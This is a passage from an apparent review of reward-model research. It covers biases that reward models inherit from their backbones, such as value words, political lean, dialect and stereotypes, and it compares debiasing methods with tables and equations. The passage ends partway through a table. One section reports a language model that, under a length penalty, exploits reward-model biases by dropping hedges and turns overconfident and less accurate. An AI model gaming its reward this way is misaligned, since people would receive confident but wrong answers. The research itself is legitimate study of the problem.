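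Across ten reward models, the choice of backbone alone explained about 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were, but most of this overlapped with how close the models were on the RewardBench leaderboard. In the best-fitting regression, the coefficient was 0.05 for backbone and 0.69 for leaderboard position. The backbone therefore explained little of the overall similarity between rankings beyond leaderboard position, though it could still matter for particular kinds of words.

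### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) studied two such kinds, using a dictionary that psychologists had developed and validated. *Agency* words concern individual goals, such as "freedom," "success" and "ability." *Communion* words concern relationships, such as "love," "family" and "friendship." The dictionary lists some words only as stems, such as "achiev-," which the researchers completed by hand. This gave 963 words, and their main test used the 162 nouns.

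They tested four reward models built on Gemma 2 and six built on Llama 3, all ranked high on the RewardBench leaderboard. Their 54 prompts were variations on one question, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. Because each reward model scores on its own scale, they compared the ranks of words rather than the scores.

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) were 0.40 to 0.43, or a little under half a standard deviation.

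These preferences are relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

The reversal matters because a word that ranked highly just for being familiar or looking like a proper answer would do so on both kinds of prompt. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher on positive prompts and lower on negative ones, as expected from a real preference. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way on both kinds of prompt, so they may not reflect values.

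Backbone is also correlated with size in this sample. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Three developers contributed models on both backbones, which helps rule out differences between developers as an explanation, but size may still influence the results.

### The same difference before reward training

If the backbone is the source, the difference should already be present in the language models. Christian and colleagues ranked the 82 nouns from the dictionary that are single tokens in both vocabularies by the probability that each language model gave them as an answer. They did this first for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, then for the versions that had only pretraining.

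In both versions, Llama ranked agency words higher on positive prompts, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the differences reversed on negative prompts. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the only source of the difference, though it might have strengthened or weakened it.

To compare the language models over their whole vocabularies, the researchers treated the difference between them as a reward model. The idea comes from the mathematics of training with rewards. Suppose a language model π<sub>1</sub> gives response *y* to prompt *x* with probability π<sub>1</sub>(*y* | *x*). Training looks for a new model π that earns high reward without moving far from π<sub>1</sub>, so it maximises

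$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second term, summed over responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved, and β sets how strongly training penalises it. At the optimum, the quantity in square brackets is the same for every response. Otherwise, shifting some probability from one response to another would improve the total. Solving for π gives the trained model, π<sub>2</sub>:

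$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward that would turn the first model into the second:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the ranking. This works for any two models that give every response some probability, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as π<sub>1</sub> and Llama as π<sub>2</sub>, the formula gives the *implicit reward* that would turn Gemma into Llama.

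In practice, the log-ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. With *p* for Gemma's probability and *q* for Llama's, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.02 and Llama with probability 0.40. The log-ratio is ln 20 ≈ 3.00, the weight is 0.21, and the score is about 0.63. A junk token with probabilities of 10<sup>−12</sup> and 10<sup>−8</sup> has a larger log-ratio, 9.21, but its score is only about 0.00000005.

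They checked the measure by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty," and comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. When the prompts had the same format as in fine-tuning, the ten highest-scoring tokens were those ten words.

### "Freedom," "Love" and model size

Across the 85,517 tokens that Llama and Gemma share, "Freedom" had the highest score when the researchers compared Llama 3.2 3B with each of three Gemma models. "Love" was last or second to last:

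| Gemma 2 model compared with Llama 3.2 3B | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 |

They then compared seven Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with the three Gemma models. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model for every Llama model, and with the size of the Llama model with one exception.

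The score also rises when a model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, so this result doesn't by itself show that larger models hold stronger values. In the made-up example, if Gemma's probability for "Freedom" fell from 0.02 to 0.0002, the score would rise from 0.63 to 1.52, even though Gemma would only have gone from rarely giving that answer to almost never giving it. Formatting also affects the scores. The 2B Gemma often began its answer with the asterisks that mark bold text, which left less probability for "Love," while the larger Gemma models rarely did.

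All 21 comparisons used instruction-tuned models. The test on pretrained-only models covered one small Llama and one small Gemma, so it doesn't show that the gap grows with size before instruction tuning. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that the gap disappears in larger backbones, the way much of the reliance on word overlap disappeared in larger encoders.

### How much preference data does it take to close the gap?

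Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each pair of runs used the same preference data and settings. They used Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

With the Skywork data, the gap between the two backbones was widest at the first saved version. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps, then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. The models moved towards each other, as the Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers," while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy."

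The gap between Llama and Gemma stopped narrowing after about 64,000 pairs (at 16 pairs per step), before the models had seen the whole dataset once. A second pass over the same data didn't narrow it further, but using a larger dataset did. With about 100,000 pairs, the final gap had largely closed. The choice of dataset made little difference.

The 100,000 figure is specific to these two backbones and this way of training. In an additional experiment, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other two models didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data and may have widened. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

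The training method might also matter, because the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how far fine-tuning can change the network's weights. Salman and colleagues' yellow-square experiment suggests that training all the weights might remove an inherited bias with less data. The runs used fixed random seeds, so it isn't clear how much the gap would vary between repeated runs.

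Some training methods may preserve the bias. Another group's "generalizable reward models" still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. These models keep the language head, the layer that predicts the next token, alongside the new layer that produces the reward. A regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, preserves the network's ability to generate text and could also preserve the preferences expressed in that text. This explanation is untested because no ordinary reward models were trained on the same pairs for comparison. The "Love" and "Freedom" models from the opening section are of this type, so they may exaggerate how much an ordinary reward model inherits.

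These runs are still the strongest evidence that reward models inherit values. They started from instruction-tuned backbones, but the earlier test found the same pattern in the versions with only pretraining, so at least part of the difference probably comes from pretraining.

It is less clear how much this difference matters in use. A word's rank as a one-word answer may be a poor guide to how a reward model scores a page of advice. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but it could not search those exhaustively. The trained models were small, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the training experiments covered only agency and communion. The researchers also did not use these reward models to train language models and check whether the difference carried over.

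### Higher scores for common words

A network that learns to predict text gives common words high probability, and some of this may carry over into rewards. Christian and colleagues tested for it in 2025 by comparing their ten models' token scores with how often each word occurs in English. Positive words are more common than negative ones, so they repeated the analysis while controlling for each word's emotional tone:

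| Prompt asks for | Models that scored common words higher | After controlling for tone |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Tone explained most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst." Common words scored higher in most models for "worst," even though the prompt was a request for something bad.

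The 2025 paper suggests that this preference comes from the pretrained backbone. That is plausible because the frequency bias that McKenna and colleagues found in language inference appeared in models with no instruction tuning. But common words may also be more frequent in the responses that people prefer, or they may be better answers to such questions. The study didn't compare a reward model with its own backbone or vary the preference data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The effect also has exceptions. For example, the Gemma-based model that put "Love" first also gave one of its highest scores to "sonder," a word that a writer invented in 2012.

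### Political lean

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the difference was bigger in larger models. However, the models had different training data, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

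The second experiment is more informative because its reward models were trained on true and false statements instead of human preferences, which might be political. The four datasets included science questions, claims about facts in Wikipedia, and simple facts written by language models. The backbones were three Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. These had only been pretrained, which rules out instruction tuning as a cause.

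Eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and backbone favoured left-leaning statements, and the lean usually grew with model size. This was after the few political examples that could be found had been removed, about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. A simple model that used only sequences of up to three words served as a check for stylistic cues. If false statements and right-leaning ones shared a feature such as negation, this model should have leaned left too. It did on the dataset of simple facts but not on the other three, so most of the lean probably wasn't a stylistic artifact.

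This leaves pretraining as a strong candidate for the source of the left lean. A network may learn from ordinary text that certain political statements tend to appear alongside accurate ones, and training it to reward truth could then raise the scores of both. But Fulay and colleagues don't determine the source, and they cite earlier work in which language models with only pretraining leaned further right than fine-tuned ones. If that holds for Pythia, the reward models didn't simply inherit an existing left lean, and fine-tuning must have drawn on something else in the backbone.

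Some of the left lean may also be accurate scoring. The lean was especially strong on climate, where left-leaning statements may agree better with the science. On taxes, the models favoured the right-leaning statements.

Language models show a similar trend with size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared popular models' answers with the positions of German parties and found a lean towards left-wing parties that was strongest in larger models. This is consistent with reward models inheriting the lean from language models, but doesn't by itself show whether the lean comes from pretraining or later training.

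### Opinions and stereotypes

Reward models also match the opinions of some groups better than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall but ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

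This doesn't fully match the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, even though two of the reward models appear in both studies. Agreeing with a group's survey answers is evidently different from preferring one political statement over another.

Features unique to one backbone can't explain a pattern that reward models on different backbones share. The pattern could come from text that all of them saw in pretraining, overlapping preference data, or the way the survey questions work as prompts. Elle trained no reward models, so the study doesn't show which of these is responsible. Describing a demographic group in the prompt hardly changed the results, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable in the models.

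Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to show less stereotyping by race and religion, but not by gender. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with how often they preferred a continuation that goes against a stereotype. The correlation was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender. With only 24 models, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, so it is stronger evidence that better models did not improve on gender than that they got worse.

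The difference might arise because developers' preference data cover racial and religious stereotypes more thoroughly. It might also arise because pretraining text strongly associates gender with occupations. The study compares finished reward models that differ in both backbone and data, so its results can't distinguish these explanations.

### Dialect

Pretraining affects how language models process dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave nine models that had only been pretrained the same problems in standard American English and in African American Language (AAL). All nine predicted the AAL versions less well, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, so a typical AAL token got a little over half the probability of a standard one.

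If reward models inherited this directly, they should score AAL lower everywhere. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that they do. The researchers used translation rules to convert RewardBench prompts and responses into AAL and tested 17 reward models. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, with statistically significant drops for 12 models. All 17 also scored the standard version of a response higher than its translation.

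On pairs of texts written by people, six models significantly preferred the standard version and nine the AAL version, mostly by small margins. Part of the penalty on translated text may therefore come from unnatural wording. But these pairs had no prompts and came mostly from social media, so they were also unlike the reward models' training data. Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of AAL in preference datasets partly explains the loss of accuracy. They didn't test this by adding AAL to the data, and pretraining text might have the same shortage.

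Elle also found no uniform penalty for African American Language (AAL) in ten reward models. Each model scored the same answer twice, once with the problem written in standard English and once with it in AAL. On average, answers scored higher with the standard English version on programming problems and slightly higher with the AAL version on logic and planning. One developer had built reward models on both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of an 8B Llama model. Average scores were 0.41 higher for standard English with the pretrained version, but 0.19 higher for AAL with the instruction-tuned one. Elle concludes that the bias isn't a fixed product of the pretrained backbone.

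That comparison suggests that instruction tuning has an influence, but it covers only two reward models. The test also changes the user's question while keeping the answer the same. Reward training depends only on differences between answers to the same question, so these gaps don't show which answer a model would choose.

### Instruction tuning and preference for related models

*RewardBench 2* (2025) offers better evidence that reward models inherit the effects of instruction tuning. Its researchers trained reward models on the same combined preference data, starting from backbones at different stages. The table gives the average score on their benchmark for the best run with each backbone:

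| Backbone | Training after pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 64.9 |
| Llama 8B | AllenAI's Tulu, first stage | 68.2 |
| Llama 8B | Meta's instruction tuning | 72.8 |
| Qwen 7B | None | 68.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen's instruction tuning | 73.3 |

Meta's instruction tuning of Llama raised the reward model's score by almost 8 points, more than the difference between reward models built on the pretrained Llama and Qwen. Reward models also inherited particular abilities. Those built on later stages of Tulu did better on factual accuracy than those built on the first stage, but worse on safety. Pretraining also affects quality. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports gains of up to about 14% from replacing the usual Llama base model with others of similar size.

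*RewardBench 2* also tested whether reward models favour text from language models in their own family. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Each group ranked responses from its own backbone's family slightly higher than the other groups did. Differences in response quality can't explain this, because all the groups judged the same responses. The effect is narrower than the sensitivity to writing style that Fein and colleagues measured, which wasn't limited to text from a reward model's own family.

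The preference held within each group of reward models trained on the same data, so it comes at least partly from the backbone. The training data also contributed, since models trained on Tulu's preference data, which include responses from Tulu, favoured Tulu's responses more than models trained on Skywork's data did.

But pretraining alone can't account for the preference. Tulu and Meta's instruction-tuned Llama started from the same pretrained network, yet reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Meta's version did. In this case, the part of the preference inherited from the backbone must have come from what the two developers did after pretraining.

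## Does debiasing still pay for reward models on strong backbones?

Debiasing often still helps reward models on strong backbones, but the gain depends more on how much bias earlier training left behind than on how strong the backbone is. A correction for hedging removed nearly half of the errors on hedged answers in each of four recent reward models. A correction for length helped an old DeBERTa model choose better answers but did little for the recent models, whose developers had already trained against a preference for length. There is less evidence about how corrected rewards affect the language models trained with them. In one experiment, a length penalty made a language model overconfident and less accurate.

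### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that a simple bias corresponds roughly to one direction in the activations, the numbers that the network passes to its reward head. To find the direction for length, they take long and short versions of correct answers to the same math problems. If *h*<sup>+</sup> are the activations for the long versions and *h*<sup>−</sup> those for the short ones, the direction *p* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

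$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

For each new response, they subtract the part of its activation *h* that lies along *p*. This is called null-space projection:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the correction removes that part completely. To correct several biases at once, they make the directions orthogonal and subtract each one.

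Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Long answers average (4, 5) and short ones (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives *p* = (0.6, 0.8). The reward head adds twice the first number to the second, so a short right answer at (3, 1) scores 7 and a long wrong answer at (4, 4) scores 12. Removing the component along *p* moves the right answer to (1.44, −1.08) and the wrong one to (0.64, −0.48). The right answer now scores higher, at 1.8 against 0.8.

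The correction removes all the information the head uses along *p*, including any information about quality. It works well only if the bias and the useful information lie in different directions.

### Results by model

The table shows the five reward models from the earlier comparison, before and after correction. The hedging figures are averages over four question sets. The last three rows use the length correction.

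| Test | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | Skywork-Qwen 8B | Skywork-Llama 8B | AllenAI-Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a hedged right answer over a wrong one | 40% → 49% | 28% → 60% | 53% → 74% | 46% → 72% | 52% → 75% |
| Chose a verbose right answer over a wrong one | 84% → 47% | 68% → 76% | 71% → 81% | 68% → 70% | 56% → 76% |
| Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness, best α | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.07 → 0.15 | 0.18 → 0.39 | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.27 → 0.33 |
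| Correlation of reward with length, RewardBench 2 | 0.61 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| RewardBench 2 accuracy | 26.4% → 24.2% | 69.8% → 69.0% | 85.4% → 85.4% | 89.4% → 89.5% | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Accuracy of the best of 64 math answers | 32.8% → 36.4% | 65.8% → 65.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 68.3% → 68.5% | 71.5% → 71.3% |

The two Skywork-Qwen models share their preference data, so they give the fairest comparison of backbones. On hedged answers, the correction improved the 0.6B model by 31 points and the 8B model by 21, but it removed almost the same share of errors from both (44% and 45%). Z-Aug likewise removed similar shares of errors from BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on HANS. On verbose math answers, the correction improved the larger Qwen model slightly more than the smaller one.

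The hedging correction also made the models' preference for direct answers depend more on whether they could answer the question. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama preferred the direct version of a right answer to the hedged version 98% of the time on questions it could answer and 94% of the time on questions it couldn't. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version 65% and 39% of the time, respectively.

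The correction for stated confidence (such as "confidence: high") needed more careful tuning. At full strength it doubled Skywork-Qwen 8B's correlation, but it cut Skywork-Llama's from 0.35 to 0.13 and AllenAI-Llama's from 0.27 to 0.10. At half strength it helped AllenAI-Llama and left Skywork-Llama almost unchanged. In the models that were already fairly well calibrated, the direction being corrected evidently contained useful information as well as bias.

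DeBERTa had been rewarding only length, so its fall from 84% to 47% is the intended result of the length correction. The other four models penalised verbose answers on math, so the correction raised their rewards for long responses. Fein and colleagues therefore regard the rise in Skywork-Llama's correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2, from 0.27 to 0.31, as a step in the right direction. But the rise wasn't statistically significant, and the correlation was already positive. A higher correlation is an improvement only if the longer responses deserve higher rewards.

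The length correction lowered average RewardBench 2 accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, with no loss for the two strongest models. In a statistical test, the corrected models were no worse than the originals, but "no worse" allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

The last row is closer to how developers use a reward model. For each math problem, the reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. Debiasing raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. Among answers to the same problem, DeBERTa's rewards had a correlation of 0.30 with length, while the other models' correlations were between −0.02 and 0.03, so those models had almost no length bias to remove.

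A judge compared the answers chosen with and without the correction on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests. After adjustment for length, the corrected choices won 51% to 54% of the time for four models but 46% for AllenAI-Llama.

The method did not work for sycophancy. Averaged over the four question sets, it reduced how often Skywork-Qwen 8B switched to a user's wrong answer from 26% to 18%, but it also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion on questions it had got wrong, from 44% to 26%. AllenAI-Llama still accepted wrong suggestions about half the time, while its acceptance of correct ones fell from 82% to 28%. A linear classifier could barely distinguish the two kinds of agreement from the models' activations, which would explain why trying to remove one also reduced the other.

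### Over-correction

A correction can go too far and create the opposite bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average reward a model gives to responses of similar length, then subtracts it from each response's reward. This assumes that quality doesn't depend on length. If longer answers are better on average, the method also subtracts some of the reward that reflects their quality.

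Combined with a fixed length penalty, the method raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on average. The largest drop was about 1 point, and some already strong models also improved.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested the same calibration on RM-Bench. Their own method finds neurons whose activity tracks one of five surface features, such as length or bold text, and fixes them at their median values. It changes less than 2% of the neurons, mostly in early layers. On easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and on hard ones the wrong answer does:

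| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Average, all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, Gemma 2 2B | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| | Length calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| | Neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| | Length calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
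| | Neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | None | 92.8% | 52.4% | 75.0% |

Length calibration made GRM nearly neutral between the two kinds of comparison, but it turned FsfairX's preference for elaborate answers into a strong preference for plain ones. FsfairX's average accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the average does not show the reversal. The neuron method did not cause a reversal, but it corrected very little. Shinoda and colleagues did not apply any of the corrections to the 70B model, so the table does not show whether a much larger backbone would gain less.

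Fein and colleagues found a related problem when they compared length calibration with their own method. Calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all AlpacaEval responses were pooled. But part of that correlation comes from differences between prompts, and a reward model only has to choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, calibration left all four newer models favouring shorter answers. It also lowered AllenAI-Llama's best-of-64 accuracy on math from 71.5% to 67.9%.

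Debiasing during training has the same risk. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a debiasing term to the training loss. Giving that term ten times its best weight nearly eliminated the measured bias but significantly lowered RewardBench accuracy.

### Training on counterexamples

Training-time debiasing methods for reward models often follow those for NLI. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that researchers had applied product of experts to response length by 2023. Other methods add training pairs in which the shortcut fails.

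CROME, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, doesn't need a list of shortcuts. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. CROME also pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question. Two answers about exercise, for example, are equally useless for a question about tax, so the reward model should score them the same, whatever their length or style. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on such a tie is

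$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. CROME keeps only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

Srivastava and colleagues compared ordinary and CROME training on three backbones. They trained both standard reward models, which score one response at a time, and pairwise models, which read two responses together. The scores are RewardBench averages:

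| Backbone | Standard, before → after | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed | Pairwise, before → after | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% → 72.5% | +6.9 | 20% | 53.8% → 70.7% | +16.9 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% → 80.8% | +8.1 | 30% | 78.2% → 83.2% | +5.0 | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% → 85.5% | +6.3 | 30% | 81.2% → 87.8% | +6.6 | 35% |

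Debiasing improved standard reward models by about the same amount on every backbone. For pairwise models, the gain was much larger on the 2B Gemma, but its pairwise model was close to chance before debiasing. This is a weak test of a trend, because the results for the two smaller backbones come from single runs and the 9B Gemma was instruction-tuned. Still, the gains show no sign of disappearing on stronger backbones, unlike Z-Aug's gains on MNLI-hard.

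RewardBench doesn't isolate shortcuts, however. Most of the 9B model's improvement came on safety and reasoning questions, and the model may have learned more about those subjects from CROME's extra pairs. reWordBench provides more direct evidence because it changes the wording or format of RewardBench items. Accuracy on it rose from 61.5% to 69.8% for the standard 9B model and from 60.0% to 72.7% for the pairwise one, while accuracy on ordinary held-out preference data fell by about half a point for both. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote the extra pairs, the pairwise model reached 67.9% on reWordBench, so some of the benefit depended on the model that wrote them.

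Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, targeted five named features instead. They started with preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned four finished reward models, with backbones from 2B to 27B, on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary examples. To measure the effect, they used 100 pairs of answers per feature that differed mainly in that feature, and compared the models' choices with those of a majority of human judges:

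| Feature | Change in how often models chose the answer with more of it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Training clearly helped with vagueness and jargon, where the models had differed most from people. Before training, the models already chose answers with lists or sycophancy no more often than people did, so training may have over-corrected them. Disagreement with people rose for both features, but neither increase is statistically significant. For sycophancy, agreement with people may also be the wrong goal, because people often like flattery.

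RewardBench scores stayed about the same. The published results combine the four reward models, so they don't show whether the 27B model gained less than the 2B one.

### Why a small bias can still matter

The best argument for continuing to debias strong reward models is that training a language model on their scores can magnify a small bias. By the formula in the previous section, training scales a response's original probability in proportion to *e*<sup>r/β</sup>, where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely before training, but the reward model gives one an extra 0.1 for its formatting. The optimal trained model produces that response 2.7 times as often as the other if β = 0.1, and 148 times as often if β = 0.02. Real training usually stops before the optimum, but an error too small to affect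 a benchmark score could still change the language model's behaviour considerably.

A stronger reward model doesn't necessarily keep the models trained on its labels from writing longer responses. Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label responses, then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the resulting preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO). With labels from the uncorrected 70B reward model, Llama's responses became 12% longer and Gemma's 27% longer. The smaller reward models had similar effects. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since the trained models also won more comparisons.

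With the neuron correction, the 2B reward model worked about as well as the 70B one for labeling Llama 3 8B's training data. Llama 3 8B won 50.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons when trained on labels from the corrected 2B model, 49.6% with labels from the 70B model, and 47.5% with labels from the uncorrected 2B model. A length penalty on the 2B model's rewards cut the raw win rate to 40.2% but gave the highest length-adjusted win rate (44.5%). With Gemma 2 9B as the language model, the corrected 2B reward model's raw win rate was almost 5 points below the 70B model's, so debiasing wasn't a reliable substitute for a larger backbone. GPT-4 Turbo, which has strong format biases of its own, judged the comparisons.

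### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting one bias can push a language model towards exploiting another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with Skywork-Llama as the reward model, and subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting with four random seeds:

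| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty rather than reward training in general caused these changes. A plausible explanation is that hedges take up tokens and the reward model already scored them lower, so dropping them was an easy way to increase the reward.

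That explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy, which could also have come from the model working through questions less fully. The experiment covers one small language model and one reward model. Skywork-Llama already scored long correct math answers too low, so a further length penalty was especially likely to over-correct. The result is good evidence that a length penalty can cause harm, but it doesn't show how often other corrections do.

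Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or lowers quality. This is because the outcome depends on the responses the language model learns to produce, which a fixed benchmark doesn't contain. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models, or to select among their responses. Researchers should then check quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, even if they meant to correct only one bias.

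None of the 30 mitigation papers they surveyed reports enough to show that a correction succeeded by this standard. For five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two cases the drop appeared only in the new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another twelve show that language models improved but don't report whether other biases changed. The remaining thirteen don't measure quality after optimisation. This doesn't mean the methods failed. The standard is also demanding, and Fein's projection method, from a group that includes several of the same researchers, doesn't meet it either.

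### Can these methods reach inherited biases?

Methods that look for shortcuts in preference data will probably miss many biases inherited from the backbone. Product of experts, for example, relies on a weak model that learns which features predict the preferred answer. If words about freedom and words about love are each equally common in preferred and rejected answers, the weak model learns nothing from them, so the method would not counter an inherited preference for one over the other.

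Methods that change the finished model or add new training pairs don't depend on where a bias came from. A developer could estimate a direction from responses that differ only in whether they emphasise individual achievement or relationships, then remove it. None of the studies in this section tried this. CROME's tied pairs might weaken such a preference, but only if they happened to differ in the relevant words. Srivastava and colleagues leave open whether CROME generalises to features unlike any in its training pairs.

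The closest test is reward models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models, which may come partly from the backbone. Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction can't eliminate this sensitivity because style is too entangled with content. But after they removed one direction from the activations, a linear classifier could barely detect style in four of the five reward models, much as with hedging. This suggests style is easier to remove than they argue, though it could still affect rewards even when a linear classifier can't detect it.

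Preferences between values are also harder to correct, because there is no clear target for how a reward model should weigh "freedom" against "love." Length and hedging biases have one, since a right answer should score higher than a wrong one however it is phrased. For values, someone has to decide what the model should prefer, and removing the distinction altogether could make it worse at judging advice in which independence or family matters.

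The main alternatives act at different stages of development:

| Remedy | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choose another backbone | Reward models on Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in their preferences | Replaces one set of inherited preferences with another |
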